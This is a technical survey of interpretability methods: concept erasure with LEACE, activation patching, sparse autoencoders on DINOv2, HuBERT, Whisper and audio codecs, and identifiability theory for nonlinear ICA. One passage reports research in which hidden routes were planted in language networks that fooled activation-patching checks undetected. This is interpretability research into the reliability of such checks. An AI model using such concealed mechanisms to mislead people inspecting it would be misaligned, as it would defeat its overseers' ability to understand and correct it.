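BERT appears to use parts of speech, since erasing them lowered its accuracy far more than erasing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct part of speech again and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered fully. Erasing information about where phrases start did no harm when the word to be predicted was visible, although a probe could decode that information well. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, the same erasure lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, compared with 57.5 for random directions. So whether a network uses a concept can depend on the test task.

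The result for grammatical relations shows how erasure can remove too much. The method deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation, and removing that many leaves hardly any information, whichever directions are chosen.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a more precise method. It proves that linear probes can't lower their training loss below that of a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activations. It then derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

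x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, this removes a single dimension. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the methods on three concepts. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than the older repeated removal, which makes that method's results hard to interpret. This never happened with LEACE or with a related method that also equalises averages.

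Making the class averages equal doesn't remove all information about the class. If a unit is −1 or +1 equally often for one class and always 0 for another, both averages are 0, but a probe that squares the value separates the classes perfectly. Later layers of a network can compute similar functions.

In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) used LEACE to erase gender before each layer in turn in versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT tuned to recognise speech. The early layers restored it almost completely, partly from nonlinear traces, but the last two layers could not.

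When LEACE erased gender throughout wav2vec 2.0, the model's word error rate on audiobooks rose only from 2.76 to 2.77 per cent, so it barely uses the gender information that LEACE removes. HuBERT's error rate rose by two-fifths, from 2.07 to 2.90 per cent. Krishnan and colleagues describe the effects as slight, but HuBERT's increase is not negligible. Without a random edit for comparison, it is unclear whether the loss of gender information caused it.

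They also found that, in the last layers, tuning had removed information about the speaker's gender from most moments of each recording and concentrated it in the first and last moments. A probe that averages over the whole recording still detects gender, although most of the activations that the recogniser converts into text no longer contain it.

### Whether the erased subspace holds the whole concept

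If erasing a concept from a model has no effect, a second copy of the concept may remain. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) propose four measurements that can detect this. They estimate a subspace for a concept such as gender, then train probes on the part of the activations inside the subspace and on the part outside it. Retention is the probe's accuracy for gender inside the subspace, and leakage is its accuracy for gender outside. The other two measurements use a second concept, such as profession. Purity is the error rate for profession inside the gender subspace, and interference is the error rate for profession outside it. Ideally, retention and purity are high, while leakage and interference are near their lowest possible values.

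They tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5 per cent of the time. The direction found by an ordinary linear probe had a retention of 99.3 per cent but a leakage of 98.7 per cent. Gender can still be decoded almost perfectly after that direction is deleted, so a network that behaves the same without it might be reading gender from elsewhere. The LEACE subspace also had a retention of 99.3 per cent, but its leakage was only 58.6 per cent. Since both directions predict gender equally well, neither can be called the gender direction.

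Phones are much easier than speakers to isolate in a subspace of HuBERT's activations. Using LEACE on the eleventh layer, Naowarat and colleagues got 82.6 per cent retention for phones, compared with 87.8 per cent possible using all the activations, and 29.6 per cent leakage. For speakers, retention was 48.9 per cent out of a possible 79.9, and leakage was 54.4 per cent. They estimated the speaker subspace from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. LEACE's guarantee applies only to the data used to compute the edit, and the directions that separate one set of voices evidently don't include all those that separate another.

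Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers and letting it grow to 500 dimensions cut leakage to 6.9 per cent. But a probe could then recognise phones inside the "speaker" subspace with an error rate of only 30.2 per cent, and erasing the subspace raised the phone error rate outside it from 12.2 to 17.1 per cent. Removing nearly all trace of the speaker therefore also removed some information about phones.

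These measurements also qualify the finding that speakers and phones occupy perpendicular subspaces. Inside a speaker subspace found by the method of Liu and colleagues, the phone error rate was 38.7 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same size. The speaker subspace therefore contains plenty of information about phones. Erasing it does little harm to phone decoding because phones are also encoded elsewhere.

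### Shifting and replacing activations

An experimenter can also change a concept's value instead of erasing it. One way is to add a multiple of a direction to the activations, as in the experiments that raised a voice's pitch. Another is activation patching, which copies part of the activations for one input into those for another. If copying the part thought to encode gender from "queen" to "king" makes a language network continue with "she" instead of "he", that part seems to control the choice of pronoun.

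The altered activations may be unlike any that real inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two units whose natural values all lie within a circle of radius 1. Copying the first unit's value from one natural point, (1, 0), into another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from its centre. They found that several common methods also produce activations that differ from natural ones.

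An unnatural change to a layer's activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. If W holds the next layer's weights and v is the unnatural part of the change, then Wv = 0 means that W(h + v) = Wh, so the next layer computes the same result with or without v. But an unnatural value may also activate units that real inputs don't activate, and the output can then change as predicted because of those units.

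In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such routes in four language networks to find out how often experimenters would notice. The routes were inactive on every test sentence, so the networks behaved as before. Two common measures of how far altered activations lie from natural ones failed to identify the changes that worked through a planted route. In the test with "he" and "she", those changes tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine changes did.

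Methods that search for the most effective direction were especially vulnerable because they reward any route to the expected answer. Liu and Chen ran such a search on the networks with planted routes. In the "he" and "she" test, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes relied mainly on those routes, except with the routes designed to be hardest to detect.

The problem looks rarer in unmodified networks. Liu and Chen checked whether successful changes depended on later units taking values outside their natural range. At most 0.8 per cent did in GPT-2 and the Pythia networks. About 30 per cent did in one test of grammar in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss cases where each unit stays within its usual range but the combination of values is unnatural.

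## Splitting representations into many sparse features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from activations alone, whereas probing, erasing and patching start from a concept a researcher has already chosen. The SAE learns a long list of directions and describes each activation using only a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what activates each direction.

### More features than units

A layer of 768 units can have at most 768 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed that networks store more features than they have units by using directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. Many features would then share each unit, which would explain why one unit can respond to both donuts and carrots.

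The arrangement works only if most features are inactive most of the time. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × E[zᵢzⱼ]

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions, each of length 1, zᵢ and zⱼ are their strengths for a given input, and E is the average over inputs. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 don't interfere if their features never occur together. If the features occur together in 1 per cent of inputs, and the product of their strengths averages 10 over those inputs, the interference is 0.8 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.08.

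*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that every representation in a network is a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary. The dictionary has many more directions than the layer has units, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and each input uses only a few of them. If the hypothesis is true, finding a network's features means finding this dictionary.

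### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is a small network that trains on the activations of another network, which stays fixed. The common top-k version computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is the representation of one image patch or one moment of sound, and b is a learned offset. The encoder W_enc gives every dictionary item a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

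An older version keeps every positive score and adds a penalty on their sum, λΣzᵢ, to the loss. This loss is close to the sparse coding objective of Olshausen and Field, except that an encoder computes the coefficients in one step instead of searching for them. A third version, batch top-k, keeps an average of k items per input, so complicated inputs can use more items than simple ones.

Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features, with directions (1, 0) for laughing, (0, 1) for whistling and (0.6, 0.8) for whispering. Let b be zero and k be 1, and suppose the encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of its direction and the activations. A whisper of strength 5 produces the activations (3, 4), and the scores are 3 for laughing, 4 for whistling and 5 for whispering. Because k is 1, the SAE keeps only the whispering score and rebuilds the activations exactly, as 5 ×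 (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Keeping all three scores would give (6, 8), twice the original activations.

But a laugh of strength 3 together with a whistle of strength 4 also produces the activations (3, 4), and the SAE would represent this as a whisper because that takes fewer features. This is usually right if people rarely laugh and whistle at once.

The top-k rule can also turn off a feature with a positive score because other features scored higher, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A feature's inactivity therefore doesn't show that its pattern is absent.

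### A dictionary of 32,000 visual features

Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 dictionary items on DINOv2's representations of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The SAE rebuilds each patch's 768 activations from eight items, and the reconstructions account for more than 88 per cent of the variance.

Linear probes were trained for three tasks to see what the features are useful for. Each feature's score is its average activation multiplied by the weight that the probe gives its direction.

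Fel and colleagues found that, for several classes in image classification, one of the most important features fires almost everywhere except on the object. They call such features "Elsewhere" concepts. In a photograph of a rabbit, the feature fires on the surrounding grass and sky, but it stops firing when the rabbit is removed, so it doesn't simply detect background. Attention makes this possible because it can pass information about the rabbit to patches elsewhere in the image. A map of where the feature fires could mislead people into thinking that the classifier recognises rabbits by their background.

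The 50 features most important for marking out regions all fired along the outlines of objects. Fel and colleagues also altered photographs in controlled ways, such as blurring away the shadows, and recorded the changes in the 100 features most important for estimating distance. Many of these fell into three groups, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and gradual changes in light, and to sudden changes in fine detail. Others responded to a mixture. DINOv2 was never given distances in training, so it must have learned these cues from flat pictures.

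These scores come from probes trained with labels, so they don't show whether DINOv2 itself uses the same features.

Some features describe the whole image. DINOv2 has four extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any image patch. Hundreds of features fire only on the registers, and the ones Fel and colleagues inspected respond to properties such as motion blur, lighting and lens effects. Only one feature fires exclusively on the summary token.

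### Directions or regions

The dictionary doesn't fit the linear representation hypothesis very well. Three of its features fire across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom, so this information isn't sparse. The features' directions also overlap more than random ones, and some are nearly opposite, such as those for black shirts and white shirts.

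Fel and colleagues suggest that concepts may instead be regions. An attention head computes a weighted average of its values, which lies within the region those values enclose, just as the average of three points lies within their triangle. The network adds the outputs of all the heads. A patch's representation could therefore be a sum of positions in several regions, near "rabbit" in a region of animals, near "brown" in a region of colours and near "fluffy" in a region of textures.

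The two views imply different results when an experimenter pushes activations along a direction. If a concept is a direction, a larger push should always produce more of the concept. If it is a place in a region, the effect should grow until the activations reach that place and then weaken as they move past it.

Fel and colleagues support regions with three observations, which they call preliminary evidence. A straight line between the representations of two patches soon leaves the area where real representations lie, while a path through neighbouring representations stays close to it. Ten corner points per picture are enough to rebuild the patches with less error than the SAE does. The corner points also form groups whose members tend to be active together.

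The first two observations are weaker than they look. A path that steps between real representations stays near them by construction, and fitting corner points to one picture is easier than fitting a single dictionary to every picture. The argument from attention is stronger, but it covers only one step of each layer. A transformer also applies other functions to the result, and these may distort the regions.

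Even if concepts are regions, combinations of SAE features can capture some of them. Zhang and colleagues analysed SAEs that keep every positive score, in which each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several features are all active has flat sides and no dents or holes. If the examples of one concept form a ring around those of another, no such combination can isolate the ring, however large the dictionary is.

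### Laughter, phones and accents

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, a speech recogniser that learned from labelled recordings. Each SAE had 6,144 dictionary items, eight times the number of units in the layer, and used an average of 50 at each moment. The SAEs learned from about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds.

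They searched for single features that could pick out a labelled sound. In HuBERT they found features for whispering in layers 1 to 5 and for laughter in layers 1 to 6. One of the whispering features, in layer 4, had an F1 score of 0.6. This score combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

A feature would score 0.6 if 60 per cent of its detections were whispers and it detected 60 per cent of the whispers. Such a feature detects a rare sound far better than a random feature would, but it still makes many errors. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

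Aparin and colleagues also gave a feature a phone label if that phone was present in more than half of the moments when the feature was active. They counted a moment as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. By this measure, the last layer of HuBERT was right 89 per cent of the time and the last layer of Whisper 92 per cent. The measure is generous because about 50 features are active at once and may carry many different labels. A high score therefore doesn't show that someone could identify the phone from the active features.

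Broader traits involve more features. Aparin and colleagues ranked the features by how well they separated the classes, rebuilt the activations from only the highest-ranked ones, and trained a classifier on the result. About 10 to 150 features were enough to preserve most of the information about a trait with two classes, such as gender or whether the speech is noisy. Erasing accent, which had five classes, required removing about 2,000 of the 6,144 features.

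These figures suggest that accent involves far more features than gender does, presumably because accent affects many phones as well as rhythm and intonation. They are weaker evidence that traits are much easier to read than to erase, because the figures for reading and erasing come from different traits. Tasks with five classes needed 500 to 3,000 features to preserve most of the information, so accent may take about as many features to read as to erase.

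A test with spoken letters shows more clearly how separate the features are. Removing the 1,152 features that best distinguished "A" left a classifier almost unable to recognise it. The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27 per cent of the features had been removed. The features for "A" are therefore partly separate from those for other vowels, but there are a great many of them, and the recordings came from only five speakers.

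Changing the features in Whisper also changed its output. Whisper, a speech recogniser, sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found the 100 features that best predicted this error and shifted them in the opposite direction. False detections fell from 37 to 11 per cent on average, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. A shift three times as large nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4 per cent.

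### Speaker traits in compressed speech

A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into short codes and turns the codes back into sound. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to study how four codecs represent accent. They averaged each recording's activations over time, ran an SAE on the averages and trained a classifier to tell North American from British accents.

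They then gave the classifier only part of the SAE's output. In one version, it received which features were active but not their strengths. In another, it received the strengths in descending order but not which features they belonged to. The table shows how many F1 points the classifier lost relative to one that used the codec's original activations, with each SAE at its sparsest setting.

| Codec | Only which features are active | Only the strengths |
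|---|---|---|
| DAC, trained to reproduce sound | 10 to 12 | 3 to 5 |
| Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, trained partly to imitate WavLM or HuBERT | 7 to 10 | 19 to 39 |

In Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, accent mostly determines which features are active, as one would expect if some features stand for particular pronunciations. In DAC, the sorted strengths alone are nearly enough for the classifier to identify accent. This is hard to reconcile with accent features, because sorted strengths don't show which features are active. The recordings came from 11 collections, so differences in recording methods may have helped the classifier.

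In a follow-up with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing SAE features changes how a voice sounds. For each pair of groups, such as women and men, they found 30 features per group that fired relatively more often for that group than for the other. They raised one group's features, lowered the other's and converted the result back into sound. Separate classifiers predicted the speaker's gender, age and accent.

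Gender gave the most consistent results. Steering women's voices towards "male" brought the classifier's probability of "female" close to zero in all five codecs. Steering men's voices towards "female" raised that probability close to 1 in three codecs, but less in DAC and EnCodec. Steering older voices to sound younger shifted the classifier's output as intended in every codec, but making young voices sound older worked less reliably. Changing accents from South Asian to North American worked better than the reverse.

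When the team changed random features in Mimi instead, the shifts were smaller, so the selected features carry information about the traits. But changing the selected features generally also raised the word error rate and lowered the predicted sound quality, so they contain other information about the speech too. Since classifiers measured the shifts, a listener might not hear the same changes in age or accent.

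### Whether the dictionary is found or made

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) always produces a dictionary of features, even if the network itself doesn't have one. One way to test whether the features come from the activations is to retrain the SAE from different random starting values. If they do, the same features should recur.

For HuBERT, Aparin and colleagues counted two features as the same if both were active in more than half of the moments when at least one was. Two features that are each active at 100 moments would need to share at least 67 of them.

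| Features that recur, in per cent | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on speech | 7 | 29 | 48 | 70 | 51 |
| Tested on music | 6 | 25 | 41 | 55 | 37 |
| Tested on other sounds | 7 | 23 | 37 | 44 | 30 |

Aparin and colleagues describe the features as stable because more than half recur when training begins from different starting values, but on speech this many recur in only two of the five layers. In layer 1, nearly all the features depend on the starting values. Sound varies continuously in pitch, loudness and spectrum, so there may be many equally good ways to divide up an early layer. Later layers separate phones more clearly, so there may be fewer good ways to divide them.

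A real feature may fail to recur because different runs may find different features when a layer has more of them than the dictionary can hold. Recurrence also doesn't prove that a feature is real. In the example with two units, every SAE that learned the same three directions would encode a laugh and a whistle as a whisper.

Ordinary SAEs for image networks also learn different directions from one run to the next. Fel and colleagues therefore required every direction in their dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, which they represented with 128,000 cluster centres. Different runs then agree more, but because this agreement results from the restriction, it is weaker evidence about DINOv2 than agreement between unrestricted runs would be.

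The dictionary also depends on assumptions built into the SAE. An ordinary SAE scores each patch separately, so shuffling the patches of a picture doesn't change the loss. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this treats neighbouring patches as independent, which they are not. The resulting features often have holes, with one feature firing on parts of a lawn and another on the patches in between.

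To correct this, Mencattini and colleagues split each patch's features into a smooth part s, which should resemble that of its neighbours, and a local part for edges and small objects. They added a penalty to the loss, which for the smooth part is proportional to

Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbouring patches. Take a row of four patches of grass. Describing all four with one feature of strength 1 gives a penalty of 0. Alternating between two features of strength 1 gives a penalty of 2 for each neighbouring pair, or 6 in total. An ordinary SAE considers both descriptions equally sparse.

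On DINOv2, the change raised the match between features and labelled regions from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent of what a linear probe achieves. It also made reconstruction worse, mainly for fine detail. On artificial data with a known dictionary, the new method recovered the true features better in about 96 per cent of comparisons.

The DINOv2 result is partly expected, because people label whole regions and the penalty favours features that cover them. The artificial data are better evidence that ignoring neighbours can break up real concepts, although they were also designed to contain smooth regions. Either way, different assumptions yield different features from the same network.

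### Testing features with labels and edited pictures

A dictionary of fragments may reconstruct activations very well, so reconstruction error can't show which dictionary is better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared SAE features with labels people had given photographs, such as "striped belly" for a bird or "umbrella" for a street scene. It matched each label with a group of up to three features and counted the group as active if any of its features was. Groups matched the labels better than single features did, so one label often corresponds to several features.

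A match may still be accidental. A feature for water would match "webbed feet" fairly well, for instance, because ducks are often photographed on ponds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They scored the features by

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in the features matched to the new property, and Δ_rem is the average change in those matched to the old one. If the features for "striped" always switched on and those for "solid" always switched off, the score would be 1 − (−1) = 2.

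In SAEs trained on CLIP, larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For top-k SAEs on bird pictures, the match improved with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more features that might fit a label by coincidence or through a related property. The pattern varied with the type of SAE, and one type showed no such decline on bird pictures.

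Klotz and colleagues also ran their tests on an SAE with random weights and on random activations. Their score for edited pictures dropped to nearly zero in both cases, as it should. A common measure of whether each feature responds to similar pictures hardly changed. Another measure, of whether similar inputs stay similar, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones. Good scores on the last two measures don't show that an SAE has learned anything.

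These controls randomise the SAE but leave CLIP trained, so they don't show what an SAE would find in an untrained image network. That would be a stricter test of whether features come from training. An untrained network could well contain selective features, since Saxe and colleagues found that random filters respond most strongly to stripes at particular angles.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared common measures of SAE quality across 27 combinations of SAE type, image network and dataset. Measures of interpretability mostly didn't agree with one another or with how well the SAE met the conditions of the linear representation hypothesis. The dictionary directions of sparser SAEs overlapped more, although the hypothesis requires both few active features and nearly perpendicular directions.

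The comparison shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately using only a few features at a time and still have features that are hard to interpret. The three types of SAE differed in more than their sparsity, which may account for the overlap. Despite its title, the paper doesn't directly test whether networks store concepts as directions.

### Naming features automatically

Tens of thousands of features are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have begun to use other models to name them. Aparin and colleagues collected the moments when a feature was active, joined them into two-second clips and ran these through a program that describes sounds in words. A language model then combined the descriptions into one name for the feature. The names included "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", which were not among the labels in the data.

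However, for a feature that responds to the sound "ba", the captioning program produced "a man is speaking". The program had been trained mainly on music and everyday sounds, so it had few words for individual speech sounds. Joining separate fragments of speech into clips may also have made the caption less accurate, because it removes the words around each fragment.

A man may have been speaking in every clip, but the name would also apply to thousands of moments when the feature is inactive. A useful name lets readers predict both when the feature is on and when it is off.

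To test names for image features, Chiaburu and colleagues divided each picture into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe each square. A language model read the descriptions for five pictures that strongly activated a feature, along with the feature's activation in each square, and suggested what the feature responds to. It then used that suggestion to predict the activations in ten other pictures, half of them chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

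Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. In one setting, shuffling the descriptions lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on what the pictures showed. In a small study of two features, one for branches and one for water, the language model and people tended to do well on the same pictures. The correlation was 0.62, but with only 14 pictures the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

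A low score may result from poor captions rather than a poor feature. The captions were meant to describe textures, shapes and colours, and a description of a small square can't mention an object that extends beyond it. An "Elsewhere" feature would be especially hard to name from such captions, because the squares where it fires show no part of the rabbit.

Even an accurate name can leave unclear what a feature responds to. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a feature called "dog", which might respond to the whole animal or only to fur. The pictures that most activate the feature would show dogs in both cases. The paper's method for CLIP takes two overlapping crops of a picture, shifted by one patch, and measures how far a feature's activity moves within the part they share. Activity that depends on fur should stay on the same patches, while activity that depends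 on the whole scene may move elsewhere.

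## When learned features must match the factors behind the data

Retraining a sparse autoencoder can give a different dictionary for the same activations. Independent component analysis (ICA) can guarantee a unique answer, but only for data that are weighted sums of independent causes. Pose and lighting don't combine as a weighted sum. Turning a head moves the shadows on it, and how they move depends on where the lamp is. A more realistic model is

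x = g(z)

where z is a list of hidden factors, such as pose and lighting, and g is the unknown process that turns them into the pixels or sound x.

A model is identifiable if the data leave only one possibility for its hidden parts. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write the condition as

p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) ⇒ θ = θ′

Here θ stands for everything the model specifies, including g and the distribution of the factors, and p_θ(x) is the resulting distribution of data. Identifiability requires that two versions of the model with the same p_θ(x) be the same version. This is too strict in practice, because no data could determine whether pose is factor 1 or factor 2, or whether to measure it in degrees or radians. Researchers therefore speak of identifiability up to stated ambiguities, such as the order and scale of the factors.

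### Rotating pose into lighting

Suppose pictures of a head depend on pose z₁ and lighting z₂, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

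y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

y₁ and y₂ are again normal, each with variance ½ + ½ = 1, and they are independent. A second model can use y₁ and y₂ as its factors, rotate them back to pose and lighting, and then apply g, which produces the same pictures with the same probabilities. A head with pose 1 and lighting 1 in the original model has y₁ = √2 and y₂ = 0 in the second. A network with one unit for y₁ and another for y₂ would fit the data perfectly, even though each unit would respond to a mix of pose and lighting. More pictures wouldn't show which model is right, because both predict the same ones.

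The example uses bell curves for simplicity, but the problem is general. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence can't determine the factors if g may be any nonlinear function. For example, we can build independent components from any two measurements, x₁ and x₂. We first replace x₁ with the share of data points that have a lower x₁. We then replace x₂ with the share that have a lower x₂ among data points with the same original x₁. The results are always independent, but starting with x₂ usually gives a different pair, so finding independent components doesn't show that they are the true factors.

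In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) examined disentanglement, the goal of having each unit follow one factor and ignore the others. They proved that any set of two or more independent continuous factors has infinitely many remixed versions with the same joint distribution, in which every new factor depends on every old one. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can stretch each into the same bell curve, rotate them together, and then undo the stretching. (Linear ICA avoids this problem because its model allows only weighted sums, which rules out the stretching.) A method that receives only x can't be right about both the original factors and a remixed version, so it needs an assumption that favours one of them, and that assumption has to be true of the data.

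### Twelve thousand autoencoders

To find out whether ordinary design choices might happen to supply the right assumption, Locatello and colleagues tested six kinds of variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder encodes a picture as a bell curve for each unit instead of a single value, with a penalty that pulls these curves towards a standard distribution. The six kinds differ in how they change the loss to encourage disentanglement. The team tried each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven collections of pictures, which makes 12,600 networks. The pictures showed simple shapes, toys and cars with known factors, so the team could use six existing scores to measure how well each network had separated those factors.

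On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Including penalty strength raised this to 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to the scores, so researchers could not use them to recognise the lucky runs. Choosing settings on one collection, where labels exist, and using them on another helped little. Settings chosen this way did at least as well as a random choice 59.3 per cent of the time, and 54.9 per cent of the time if the score changed too. Locatello and colleagues fixed the six strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths, but this doesn't affect the result about seeds.

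Disentanglement scores are a weak point of the whole field. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, reports that what counts as disentangled can depend on the score used. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that each standard score relies on assumptions about both the data and the network. When those assumptions fail, a score can be systematically too high for networks that haven't recovered the factors or too low for networks that have.

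### Time and class as clues

The impossibility results assume that the learner has nothing but x. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, add a second observed variable u, such as the time of each measurement. Their method learns to tell real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u is random. Khemakhem and colleagues use the same idea in a variational autoencoder, where u could also be a class label. The key assumption is that the factors are independent once u is known:

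p(z | u) = p₁(z₁ | u) · p₂(z₂ | u) · …

For example, suppose the pictures of the head come from two films. In film A, pose has variance 4 and lighting has variance 1, and in film B the variances are swapped. The rotated factors y₁ and y₂ have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in film A and +1.5 in film B. They are no longer independent within either film, so the assumption excludes them.

The theorem requires u to take at least nk + 1 values that affect the factors in sufficiently different ways, where n is the number of factors and k is how many adjustable numbers each factor's distribution depends on. Here there are two factors and only their variances change, so n is 2, k is 1 and three films are enough, for example if both variances are 1 in the third. The factors are then identifiable up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. If the films differed only in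 the averages of normally distributed factors, y₁ and y₂ would remain independent in every film, so the rotation could not be ruled out.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial signals with five factors and 40 time segments. The recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three autoencoders without u failed to recover them. In another test, one measured signal was enough to tell the segments apart, so an earlier method that learns by classifying segments reached high accuracy without separating the factors. Similarly, a network can work out where patches belong in an image from the color fringes left by the lens.

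Suitable side information is easy to find for real data, since video frames have times and many speech recordings have speaker labels. The assumption that the factors are independent given this information is less plausible. For example, loudness and pitch tend to rise together when people raise their voices, even for a single speaker. The theorem also requires that different settings of the factors always produce different data when there is no noise. A photograph in which one car completely hides another violates this, because the hidden car could be any colour. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that these guarantees hold only as the amount of data tends to infinity, so they don't show how much data is enough.

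### Pairs with similar factors

Contrastive learning gets its extra information from pairs. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved a guarantee for InfoNCE, the loss that SimCLR uses. They assume that the true factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the two members of a matching pair have similar factors:

p(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(κ z · z̃)

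where z and z̃ are the factors of the two members and κ sets how similar they tend to be. With an unlimited number of wrong answers, the loss measures how far this distribution is from the one implied by the similarities between the network's outputs. It is lowest when the two agree, so the similarity between two outputs has to be proportional to the similarity between their factors. The only smooth maps of a sphere that preserve all these similarities are rotations and reflections. The network's output is therefore Az, where A is a rotation or reflection with a constant scaling.

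This is far better than an arbitrary nonlinear mixture, but a rotation can still mix pose and lighting. A linear probe could read either factor, even if no single unit represents it. A different measure of distance in the loss can remove the rotation if that measure matches how pairs differ in the data. It works, for example, if matching pictures tend to differ a lot in a few factors and hardly at all in the rest.

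Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on 250,000 computer-generated pictures of a teapot that varied in ten factors, including its position, rotation and colour. When the assumptions held, a linear regression on the network's output explained 96.7 per cent of the variance in the true factors, compared with 5.3 per cent for a regression on the pixels. In this version, the outputs were restricted to a box, as the true factors were. Without that restriction, the regression still explained 96.4 per cent, but the units mixed the factors together, and the average correlation between each factor and its matching unit fell from 0.98 to 0.55.

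Restricting the outputs to a sphere, as SimCLR does, lowered the explained variance to 65.7 per cent. Also making the pairs with SimCLR's crops and colour changes lowered it to 45.5 per cent. These augmentations leave some factors unchanged and change others drastically, whereas the theorem assumes that every factor changes a little.

Nobody has a list of the true factors behind ordinary photographs, so researchers can't run the same test on them. The study's closest substitute is a set of pedestrian outlines from street videos, with neighbouring frames as pairs. A loss suited to a few large changes recovered the factors with a correlation of 0.77, against 0.58 for one that assumes normally distributed changes. The theorem doesn't directly apply to speech networks such as wav2vec 2.0, which match a hidden moment of audio to a learned code instead of pairing two recordings with similar factors.

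### What augmentations leave alone

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, start from what augmentations do. They split the factors into content c, which an augmentation never changes, and style s, which it may change. Unlike the other theorems, theirs allows the factors to depend on one another. It applies to a network f that minimises

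E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x))

where x̃ is the augmented version of x, E is the average over the data, and H is the entropy, which measures how widely the outputs spread. InfoNCE approximates this loss when there are many wrong answers. If the output depended on style, it would differ between x and x̃ and raise the first term. If it left out part of the content, it could spread less widely. The best network therefore encodes all of the content and none of the style, provided that every style factor has some chance of changing and the output has as many dimensions as the content.

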